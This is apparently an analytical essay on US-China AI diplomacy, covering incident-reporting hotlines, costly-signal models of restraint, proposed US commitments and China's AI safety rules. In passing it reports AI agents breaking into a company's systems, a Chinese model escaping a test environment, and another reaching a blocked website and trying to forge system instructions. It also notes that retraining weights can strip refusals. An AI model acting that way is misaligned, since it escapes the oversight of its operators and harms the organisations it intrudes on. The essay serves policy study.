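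Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the United States and China would need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could notify each other. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle the notifications. Without domestic reporting, a government might know nothing about an accident at one of its own companies, and its rival could mistake that ignorance for guilt.

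Experts differ on what the channel should cover. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks and quickly refer any incident involving nuclear command systems to the two leaders. A low threshold would give both staffs practice on small cases but require companies to reveal more of their failures to a foreign rival. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

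A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a hotline for years. A hotline is most valuable in a crisis, which is also when a government may refuse to talk to show its anger.

If both countries used the channel honestly for a few years, each would have grounds to trust the other's accident reports. Each would learn much less about the other's long-term aims, because even an expansionist state would have reason to report accidents.

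### How each side explains the other's behavior

The clearest evidence of Chinese opinion is the public statements of ministries, which protested against the chip rules and welcomed the dialogue. SCMP's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* reports that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" after the May summit. On the American side, Bessent said in November that keeping a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. These statements show what each government wants the other to hear, which may differ from what its leaders believe.

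According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Dulles similarly took friendly Soviet acts in the 1950s as signs of weakness. If Chinese leaders share the commentators' view, an American offer to talk will not improve their opinion of American intentions, but they may not share it. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, the OpenAI incident is a reason for the two governments to keep talking. The commentary also calls it regrettable that China has not set out a clear public agenda of its own, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

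Chris McGuire, a former U.S. National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

Observers can also mistake an event for a deliberate signal. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, people looked for hints about chip policy in whether Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, would go with him. Huang was not on the first list of business leaders but boarded the president's plane during a stop in Alaska, which led to speculation about a last-minute decision. Fudan CGAIG cites press reports that he had arranged this two days earlier.

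Trump gave Xi a more personal reassurance in Shenzhen, telling him that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, was encouraged that Trump's approach to China had survived his party's losses in that month's midterm elections. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and he can't make that promise for the next president.

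## Signals a democracy ahead in AI could send

By November 2026, the United States and China had each endorsed human control of AI, but neither had given the other much evidence of how it would use a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think the United States may acquire powerful AI well before other countries, and they look for ways it could convince rivals that it would not dominate them even if it easily could. If a rival instead expected the United States to use its lead to threaten the rival's survival, it might start a preventive war, even at some risk of nuclear escalation.

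CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in its October 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. A public commitment to test AI models ties a government's hands. Building the test facilities is a sunk cost, keeping track of the chips in data centers is an installment cost, and investing in models that people can interpret is a reducible cost. CSET also warned that American promotion of "democratic AI" could cause a rift with partners who did not share those values. An authoritarian rival might see it as a campaign against its political system.

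Private companies build most American AI, but a rival may not distinguish them from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, to American state power. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes matching messages from the public and private sectors as a powerful source of costly signals. By the same reasoning, a president's promise of restraint can become less credible when an AI company's chief executive boasts of dominance.

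### What would make a rival attack

Suppose a preventive war would cost the rival 30 and domination by the leader would cost it 100. These numbers and the probabilities that follow are invented. The rival does better to stay peaceful while it puts the risk of domination below 0.3. That risk depends on three judgments:

- It sees a 0.5 chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all.
- If one is possible, it sees a 0.5 chance that the leader will get it.
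- If the leader gets it, the rival sees a 0.9 chance that the leader will use it to dominate.

Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.225, so the rival stays peaceful although it hardly trusts the leader. Even if it were certain of misuse, the risk would be only 0.25. As AI improves and the first two doubts fade, trust matters more:

| Chance that the advantage is possible | Chance that the leader gets it | Belief in misuse must stay below |
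|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

A leader that waits until its advantage is certain has to lower the probability the rival assigns to misuse from 0.9 to below 0.3. A single signal would do this only if a benign leader were more than 21 times as likely to send it as an aggressive one.

The first two doubts are reasonable today. Patell and Guest themselves think a decisive advantage may be impossible, because its holder would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China appear more likely than their US counterparts to be skeptical of the approach behind today's large language models.

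A rival also has to consider whether war would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If war meant a loss of 30 for the rival and had only an even chance of stopping the leader, half of the original risk would remain. War would then make sense only if the original risk were above 0.6.

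Promises of restraint do not address the fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. IAPS points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from its makers', could disempower both countries. Suppose the advantage is certain and the leader has cut the rival's belief in misuse to 0.2. If the rival sees a further 0.15 chance that the leader will lose control, with equally bad results, the total risk is 0.35 and war looks worthwhile again. The leader would therefore also have to show that it could control its AI.

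### Why future dominance weakens today's signals

Patell and Guest identify two problems that advanced AI makes worse. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a signal sent now has to remain credible in a future where the sender is far stronger, and a cost that looks large today may then look trivial. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad, about 3 percent of its annual output, as a guarantee of good behavior. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would equal only 0.3 percent of output.

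Reputation may also stop restraining a state that gains a decisive advantage. States usually keep promises to each other partly because they will have to deal with each other again, but a state that far ahead might no longer care whether others would trade or sign treaties with it. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by ruling as a hated tyrant instead of outgrowing its rivals, but probably not enough to make its promise credible by itself.

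The second is the type-shift problem. In signaling models, a state's aims usually stay the same, but voters can replace a restrained president with an aggressive one. The same president may also change as the state nears dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival can learn little from past conduct about how anyone would use it.

Costlier signals can address the power-shift problem but may not solve the type-shift problem, because a rival could be sure that today's president is sincere and still fear a successor.

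### What the four costs can do

Patell and Guest model these problems as a three-step game in the appendices to their paper. The leader, which knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, first chooses a signal of size *m*. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If the rival does not start a war, the leader obtains the advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival. Domination is worse for the rival than war, and it is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

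The table gives an aggressive leader's payoffs. A restrained leader's are the same except that *V* is 0.

| Kind of cost | Rival starts a war | Leader dominates | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Tying hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose a leader would lose *c* = 30 in a war, and an aggressive leader that avoids the war would gain *V* = 150 later. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid the war, and an aggressive leader would accept one of up to 180. As in the earlier example of a surprise attack, the rival therefore can't tell which type it faces from either a sunk cost or an installment cost.

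In the model, a restrained leader's only gain from being believed is avoiding war. A sunk cost could separate the two types if peace also brought the restrained leader benefits worth more than 150. But few such benefits are likely to be worth more to that leader than lasting dominance is worth to a government that wants it.

Tying hands and reducible costs also work as they did in that example. Both types of leader again accept them, this time because refusing would bring war. But a penalty or deposit of at least 150 makes even an aggressive leader hold back. In this model, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway.

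Patell and Guest find one exception, in which these two costs would reveal whether the leader is aggressive. An aggressive leader might fear leaving its advantage unused more than it feared war, perhaps because it expected the rival to catch up. Such a leader would fight at once rather than make the promise if breaking it would cost at least 180. This exception is of little help to the rival, which learns that the leader is aggressive only once they are at war.

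The leading democracy could also change from restrained to aggressive. Even a rival that fully trusts the present government should stay peaceful only if the chance of such a change is no more than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm from being dominated, which is 0.3 in the example. If each presidential election has a 15 percent chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one, the risk is about 28 percent after two elections and 39 percent after three. Turnover alone would not justify a war if the rival expects to catch up within eight years, but it might if catching up would take longer.

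Patell and Guest's formula counts every change to an aggressive government as leading to domination. But by their own reasoning, a penalty of 150 would also restrain an aggressive successor. The formula applies if the penalty is smaller, if the successor can escape it, or if the successor wants dominance more than Patell and Guest assume. A democracy ahead in AI can therefore reduce the type-shift problem by choosing measures that would also bind a more aggressive successor.

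### Measures the United States could take

Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure would be enough, but think several together might be. The table shows how officials in an autocracy might assess the main measures.

| Measure | Cost to the United States | What the rival can see | How easily Washington can reverse it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Officials' time and some criticism at home | Statements and meetings | At once | An aggressive government would say the same |
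| Sovereignty rules for AI models | Some military uses | Published rules, but not the models the military runs | Quickly, by retraining a model | Washington can order a version without the rules |
| Choice of personnel | Fewer candidates for senior posts | Officials' records | The president can dismiss them | The next president will choose others |
| Rules on internal use | Slower work and more auditing | The text, but rarely whether officials obey it | By a new directive | Secret programs will be exempt |
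| War powers laws | Less freedom for the president | Votes and laws | Congress must repeal them, but a president may interpret them narrowly | Congress may want war too |
| Hardware limits | Lost capabilities and research | Chips that inspectors can examine | Hard for altered chips, easier with secret ones | There may be hidden data centers |
| Escrow | Use or control of the assets | The deposit and its terms | Hard without the holder's consent, except by force | The deposit is too small |
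| Automatic degradation | A false alarm could disable American systems | Little without intrusive inspection | Possible if replacements lack the mechanism | There may be a secret override |

Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but officials can also use talks to negotiate costlier measures and find out whether the rival is considering preventive action. Repeating an assurance helps a little with type shifts, since others get some warning if a government stops repeating it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Preparing for verification would help more than another general pledge, because many of the other measures depend on verification.

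### Rules for AI models and chips

A model specification is a document that describes how developers want an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The model could then refuse to help plan an attack that would violate another country's sovereignty. They think even a rule that Americans could easily get around would be some evidence of what the United States values.

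A rival would have good reason to doubt that the rule would hold. Users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The rival would need to know that the original model followed the rule and that nobody had since changed it. It might also doubt that a company could hold the government to such limits. Foreign Policy (2026) notes that autonomous weapons were a sticking point in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading AI company.

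The word "sovereignty" would also cause trouble because Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory. The specification would have to settle whether a model could help Taiwan defend itself. Beijing might call the rule worthless if it allowed such help, but a ban would alarm Taiwan and American allies. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could prohibit models from helping to disable another country's nuclear deterrent or overthrow its government, the acts an authoritarian rival has most reason to fear.

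Hardware might enforce some limits more reliably than training. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms on AI chips that could stop a system from having certain capabilities. Engineers may need several years to develop them. Even then, an AI without obvious military skills could contribute to scientific research that leads to new weapons. Blocking all such research would also prevent many medical and industrial discoveries.

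The United States would also have to prove that it had no undeclared systems. To rule out secret data centers, it might have to let others track large amounts of computing power on its territory. Some of the information they gathered could help a rival build better AI or choose targets for an attack.

A hardware or software limit that made domination impossible would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It would reassure a rival completely, because the leading democracy's aims would no longer matter. But AI systems already help build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to create a successor without the limit. Researchers do not know how to ensure this. A system that protected its rules this strongly could also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in them.

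### Personnel, secrecy and war powers

The president could appoint military and political leaders with a long record of caution about using force. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions, so a foreign ruler might take such appointments seriously. But a record from before the country had an AI advantage is weak evidence of how someone would behave once it had one, and the president can replace these appointees at any time.

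The government could also limit how its own staff use AI. Patell and Guest suggest giving as few people as possible access to models without the sovereignty rule, auditing any decision to remove the rule, and changing the specification only through a public process. An official who wanted to misuse a model would then have to break more rules and involve more people. Research on making models follow their specifications would be a weaker signal, because developers want models to do that anyway.

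The weapons that worry a rival most would probably be among the most secret. The Pentagon protects such technology in Special Access Programs, and the defense secretary can limit reports on some of these programs to a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending those limits for AI-derived weapons and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They warn that this could also reveal that the weapons were coming.

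In the earlier example, the rival first put the risk at 0.225. Suppose new rules for secret AI weapons cut its estimate of the chance of misuse from 0.9 to 0.5, but also raised the other two estimates from 0.5 to 0.8, because the rival concluded that the weapons must be close. The risk would rise to 0.32, above the threshold for war. A government can reduce this danger by adopting general rules early, before a change in secrecy policy would suggest a breakthrough.

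Congress could also make it harder for a president to use the advantage. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report such attacks within 48 hours and end them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to continue. The executive branch argued that the 60-day limit did not cover its air operations in Libya in 2011, and that its strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

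Patell and Guest propose a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. It would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

The attack might also be covert. Presidents normally have to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but in exceptional cases they can tell only eight senior members, or explain afterward why they gave no notice. Patell and Guest suggest replacing the current requirement to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline, and requiring wider notice when an operation could amount to using force.

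A war powers law requiring Congress to approve an attack is harder to reverse than a presidential directive, and foreigners can follow the votes on it. It also binds later presidents, which helps if their intentions differ from those of the president who signed it. But the law reassures Beijing only if Congress might refuse approval and the president would obey. A Chinese official could doubt both, because many members of Congress favor a hard line on China and constraints on the president have weakened by V-Dem's measures.

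### Deposits and automatic penalties

Escrow comes closest to what the formal model requires, because the leader would lose something concrete by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest discuss three difficulties. If the holder returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could simply wait for it. A deposit small enough for Congress to accept might be too small to deter a breach. And a leader strong enough to dominate its rival might be able to take the deposit back by force.

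Computer chips could solve the first difficulty. The United States would place many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Using the chips in the meantime would make an indefinite deposit easier for Americans to accept. If the host could destroy them quickly, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The deposit would still have to grow as the gains from dominance grew, or the power-shift problem would return. The United States could also build more chips at home, which would make those abroad less important.

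A rival would care a great deal about which country held the chips, because Beijing would hardly trust an American ally to destroy them. Washington would also doubt that one of China's partners would leave them alone.

Automatic degradation would remove the need for a trusted holder. A mechanism might cut power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. When Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025, Russia and China rejected it as invalid. An automatic mechanism might avoid such disputes, but governments would first have to agree on what evidence should trigger it.

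The United States would have its own reason to refuse. A rival could forge evidence of an American strike to disable American systems just before attacking. A manual override would reduce that risk, but the rival would then ask who controlled it.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked. These would need to make up a large part of the American arsenal, since a rival would otherwise fear the rest. They would also have to detect correctly whether an attack had occurred, and each side would have reason to fool them. A weapon that switched itself off inside the rival's borders would be simpler, because it would only need to determine its own location.

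Patell and Guest admit that these mechanisms are speculative and that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. The more practical measures are also weaker backups for one another than their number suggests, because a single president might defeat three of them by ignoring Congress, dismissing cautious officials and ordering a company to retrain its models. Combining measures helps most when different people would have to agree to undo them.

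### The charge of needless concession

Many Americans see the lead itself as the best source of safety. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, set out how America could win the AGI competition with China. It called for large government programs modeled on ones like the Manhattan Project. Someone who shares the memo's aim could respond to Patell and Guest's paper, published a year later, by asking why the leader should limit itself to please a rival.

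Patell and Guest reply that restraint benefits America itself. A preventive war with a major power would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. To avoid one, it would have to give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

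Patell and Guest are persuasive about the promise itself, since a government that does not want to dominate anyone loses little by renouncing domination. Their account of how to make the promise credible is less complete. Inspections can expose secrets, and a limit on first strikes could weaken the defense of an ally. Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how likely preventive war is, and they note that other writers' estimates vary widely. They also acknowledge that once the United States can bind itself, adversaries may press it to accept other limits that it should refuse. A commitment covering only other states' survival would be easier to defend at home than one that also covered trade or alliances.

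Others doubt that promises can work at all. Patell and Guest quote Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if the rival came close to dominance. Mazarr replies that nobody could identify the right moment to attack, and that both sides would watch each other with dangerous suspicion. The objection to relying on trust is strongest when a sudden and complete advantage is certain, which is also when Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest.

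Mazarr expects AI's advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will on another. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two trust each other too little for such promises to remove their fears, and relies more on making each society hard to cripple. The country that was behind would probably give up more by making this promise, because it would lose a possible way to stop the leader.

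Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to deter conflict by protecting the AI industry and countering an adversary's new military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Such defenses help even if no one believes the leader's promises, but they may not reassure a rival. If the leader can protect its data centers from any attack, the rival loses a chance to stop it later and may feel more pressure to act soon.

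CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which Patell and Guest cite as related work, recommends a different kind of "restraint", with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. It says that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence. Withdrawing forces from Asia would be a visible concession to Beijing, although the article does not propose it as a signal. The article also recommends that America keep leading in AI and replace some troops with drones, neither of which would reassure a rival that feared AI-powered weapons.

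A rival would judge any promise of restraint alongside the rest of American policy. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes that policy as a race that requires maximum acceleration and keeping advanced chips from Beijing. A government can seek a lead and still intend to use it peacefully, but it has to show this through how it uses its power. Mazarr suggests that the United States demonstrate restraint in using new AI capabilities as they arrive. If progress is gradual, restraint with each capability would give the rival some evidence before American power increases again. An aggressive state could fake restraint while its advantage was small, but its behavior would become harder to explain as deception if it kept passing up larger gains.

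## Signals an authoritarian AI developer could send

Many measures open to Washington depend on people who could expose or resist a breach, such as members of Congress, auditors and reporters. An autocracy has fewer such people. If Beijing promised never to use AI against another country's nuclear forces and then secretly broke the promise, no independent court could make the government open its records, and a Chinese journalist who found out could not safely publish the story. An autocrat can also change course quickly. China kept strict COVID-19 controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in late 2022. Senior officials can sometimes punish an autocrat who breaks his word, as Weeks argued, but foreigners can't tell whether Xi's colleagues still could.

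The same concentration of power lets an autocrat impose losses on his country's companies that a president would struggle to get Congress to approve. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In AI, Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. A government with this much control over companies could also order its AI developers to slow down.

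### What China requires of its developers

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services for the public. Under a 2023 regulation, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the content must uphold "core socialist values". The regulation does not apply to models that a company or institute builds without offering them to the Chinese public, which excludes the internal and military systems that would worry a rival most. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to a Chinese industry bulletin. CSET classes licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs, but companies would bear most of the cost of the 2023 requirements.

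China addresses the most dangerous AI risks mainly in non-binding guidance. In September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The preface describes AI as beginning to improve itself recursively, and calls for vigilance over whether it will develop beyond human prediction and control. "Preventing loss of control" is part of one of the framework's five principles, but the same chapter names innovation as the first priority. An associate professor of law told CCTV's program *News 1+1* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, although regulators can judge companies against it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the previous version was not binding either, but thought it might preview later standards and regulations.

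Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. According to AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 of them signed a set of commitments in December 2024, closely modeled on the promises that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, signed but was missing from an expanded version the next July. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay by advocates of stricter rules, adds that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy and that DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without documented safety testing. The essay also notes that the Chinese government already has the legal tools to require such policies.

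China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its creation pivotal for the governance of advanced AI in China. But according to AI Frontiers, the association had no dedicated staff or budget that year and mainly represented China in international discussions. One member, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, has done more practical work. It published a framework for managing severe risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using software from the British institute.

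### Which rules are evidence about foreign aims

It is hard to judge whether a peaceful Chinese government would be more likely than an expansionist one to adopt a given AI rule, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The English title of the companies' 2025 pledge, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, uses both words to translate it.

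The South Korean news site OhmyNews notes that Framework 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks Americans discuss, but also threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The framework also classifies foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. A government can therefore enforce much of this framework without giving up anything that would help it dominate other countries. A ruler who censors chatbots to protect his party would do so whether or not he planned to attack his neighbors.

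Rules against loss of control can reveal more, because careful testing takes time and a government racing for dominance would be tempted to skip it. But such a government also needs weapons that obey it, so it would willingly adopt tests that caused no delay. The invented figures below show how an American analyst might judge four kinds of rule, starting from a prior trust of 0.3.

| Rule | Security-seeking governments that would adopt it | Expansionist governments that would adopt it | Trust afterward |
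|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of chatbots | 95% | 95% | 0.30 |
| Ban on exporting AI hacking tools | 60% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Loss-of-control tests that delay nobody | 80% | 70% | 0.33 |
| A ban on using the country's best model, even at home, until it passes those tests | 40% | 10% | 0.63 |

The export ban that China proposed on October 16, 2026 lowers trust because it keeps AI systems that could serve as weapons inside the country. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the systems that the draft would forbid companies to export, including those that are good at running malicious code, escaping from test environments and copying themselves. The ban would not stop Chinese companies or the Chinese army from building these systems, though an American reader could mistake it for a rule against loss of control. An analyst quoted in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber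 capabilities amid proposed export ban* thinks Beijing increasingly views such systems as strategic assets. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, writing before the draft came out, could not tell whether talk of export controls came from concern about AI's behavior or from fear of losing Chinese know-how.

A Chinese rule meant to prevent loss of control over AI can be useful to Washington even when it reveals nothing about China's aims. The United States has reason to fear a Chinese system that nobody controls, as well as one firmly under Beijing's control, and good tests reduce the first danger.

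### Testing six possible signals

A democracy can judge any signal from an authoritarian AI developer by whether an expansionist state would send it too, whether outsiders can observe it, and how fast the sender could reverse it.

| Signal | Would an expansionist state do it too? | What can a democracy observe? | How fast could the sender reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that slow national companies | Unlikely, unless a secret state program continues | Delayed releases, but not secret programs | Overnight, but it can't recover the lost months |
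| Admitting foreign evaluators | It might, if it could hide its best model | The systems that evaluators get to test | In a day, but expelling them is a warning |
| Prompt disclosure of its own AI incidents | Yes, for accidents its rival would discover anyway | Reports, but not omissions | By staying silent about the next one |
| Release of model weights | Often, to gain users and influence abroad | Everything the released model can do | Never for that model, at once for the next |
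| Limits on data-center construction | Unlikely, if it has enough chips to fill more | Large sites, by satellite | Perhaps a year or more for a large site |
| Military rules on human control | Yes, if the wording is loose | The text, but not the software | With a software update |

An autocrat makes the best use of its power by limiting national companies. Beijing could forbid any developer to train a more capable model until its previous one had passed a published test. The companies would lose customers to foreign competitors, and China would fall further behind. But Washington would have to rule out the possibility that Beijing was holding back private companies while moving their engineers and chips into a military program. A limit would therefore be more convincing if it also covered state laboratories.

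Foreign evaluators could help check that. They can test models with public weights without an invitation. The British AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Ding and Anderson report that the model broke out of the test environment. In a joint evaluation mentioned by Lawfare, American and British evaluators put the same model about six months behind the American frontier. Evaluators would need Beijing's consent to examine Chinese companies' unreleased models, which are the most relevant to a surprise lead.

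China has moved only slightly in this direction. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab suggested in March 2026 that countries explore recognizing each other's test results. That would let Americans read Chinese results without entering a Chinese laboratory. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has.

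Evaluators have some value even if the host can expel them, because the expulsion warns other governments. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002, and other governments had almost four years to respond before its first nuclear test. Such a warning would be much less useful in AI if a state could gain a decisive advantage within a few months of expelling evaluators.

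China's secrecy does the most harm in the disclosure of incidents. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law does not require public disclosure of all such incidents either. But Hugging Face, the victim of the OpenAI agents' break-in, was the first to tell the public about it, and a Chinese victim might not be free to do so. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

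Chinese developers admit to smaller problems in their technical papers. DeepSeek reported that during training one of its models reached an outside website despite blocked access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. None of the papers Colville examined describes a model escaping from a properly secured environment or harming another organization's systems. Outsiders can't tell whether this has never happened or companies have kept it quiet. On Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China analyst Kendra Schaefer expects that after a major incident Beijing would withhold information about what had happened, as it did with COVID-19.

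As with the incident channel, even an expansionist China would have reason to report an accident that had already reached American computers. Reporting a purely domestic accident would be stronger evidence that China was not expansionist, because it would be admitting a weakness that the United States might never have found.

### Releasing weights and withholding them

Publishing a model's weights gives other countries a copy that the developer can never recall. A state seeking a decisive advantage would not want to do this with its best model, so regular releases are some evidence against a secret lead. Outsiders still have to judge whether the published model is the developer's best. Developers also usually keep their training data and code private.

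An expansionist state might publish its second-best model to gain influence. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on them, which gives the Communist Party leverage. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries and widen the market for Chinese chips. Publication can also frighten a democracy because criminals can use the weights too. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

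In late 2026 some companies became more cautious. Alibaba released its newest main Qwen model without the weights. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This promise requires a company to give up little while American models define the frontier. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark.

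The October draft would also require export licenses for the weights of leading models. It would cover any model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk found that four Chinese models had passed the size threshold, while the largest training runs had used only about a fifth of the computing threshold. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. The draft also provides for "automatic" licenses, so the rule could be little more than paperwork. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the controls in an October 2026 headline as "not the end of open weight".

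In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. If so, a democracy should be slow to infer Beijing's motives from a decision to release or withhold weights. Beijing might withhold weights because it is worried about hackers or because it wants to keep an advantage for itself. The first reason would seem much more likely if Beijing let foreign evaluators test the withheld model.

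### Data centers and weapons

A limit on data centers would be easier to verify than most AI rules, because large sites need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. It would also restrict something an expansionist state needs. But the limit has to be lower than what the state could otherwise use. If China had chips for three gigawatts of data centers and promised not to build more than five, it would give up nothing until it had chips for more than five. According to the Lawfare article, Chinese researchers said they were short of computing power, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that companies have learned to manage the scarcity.

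China does not appear to have offered such a limit. If it did, Washington would also want to know about smaller, scattered sites and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing would object that a limit could lock in the American lead that chip controls already protect.

Rules on human control of weapons are easy to announce and almost impossible to check. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China counted an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, it was impossible to switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so even an aggressive state could promise not to build one. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomy in weapons, but no comparable Chinese directive is public. If China published one, Americans would learn what Chinese officers are supposed to do, but they could not tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for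 a human order.

A stronger signal would be to build the delay into the hardware and let foreign officers inspect it. For example, a launcher could be made unable to fire until an operator turns a key. An army that expected to gain from fast automated attacks would give up some of that gain by accepting this. It would also have to show that it had no other launchers.

### Is China's safety policy sincere?

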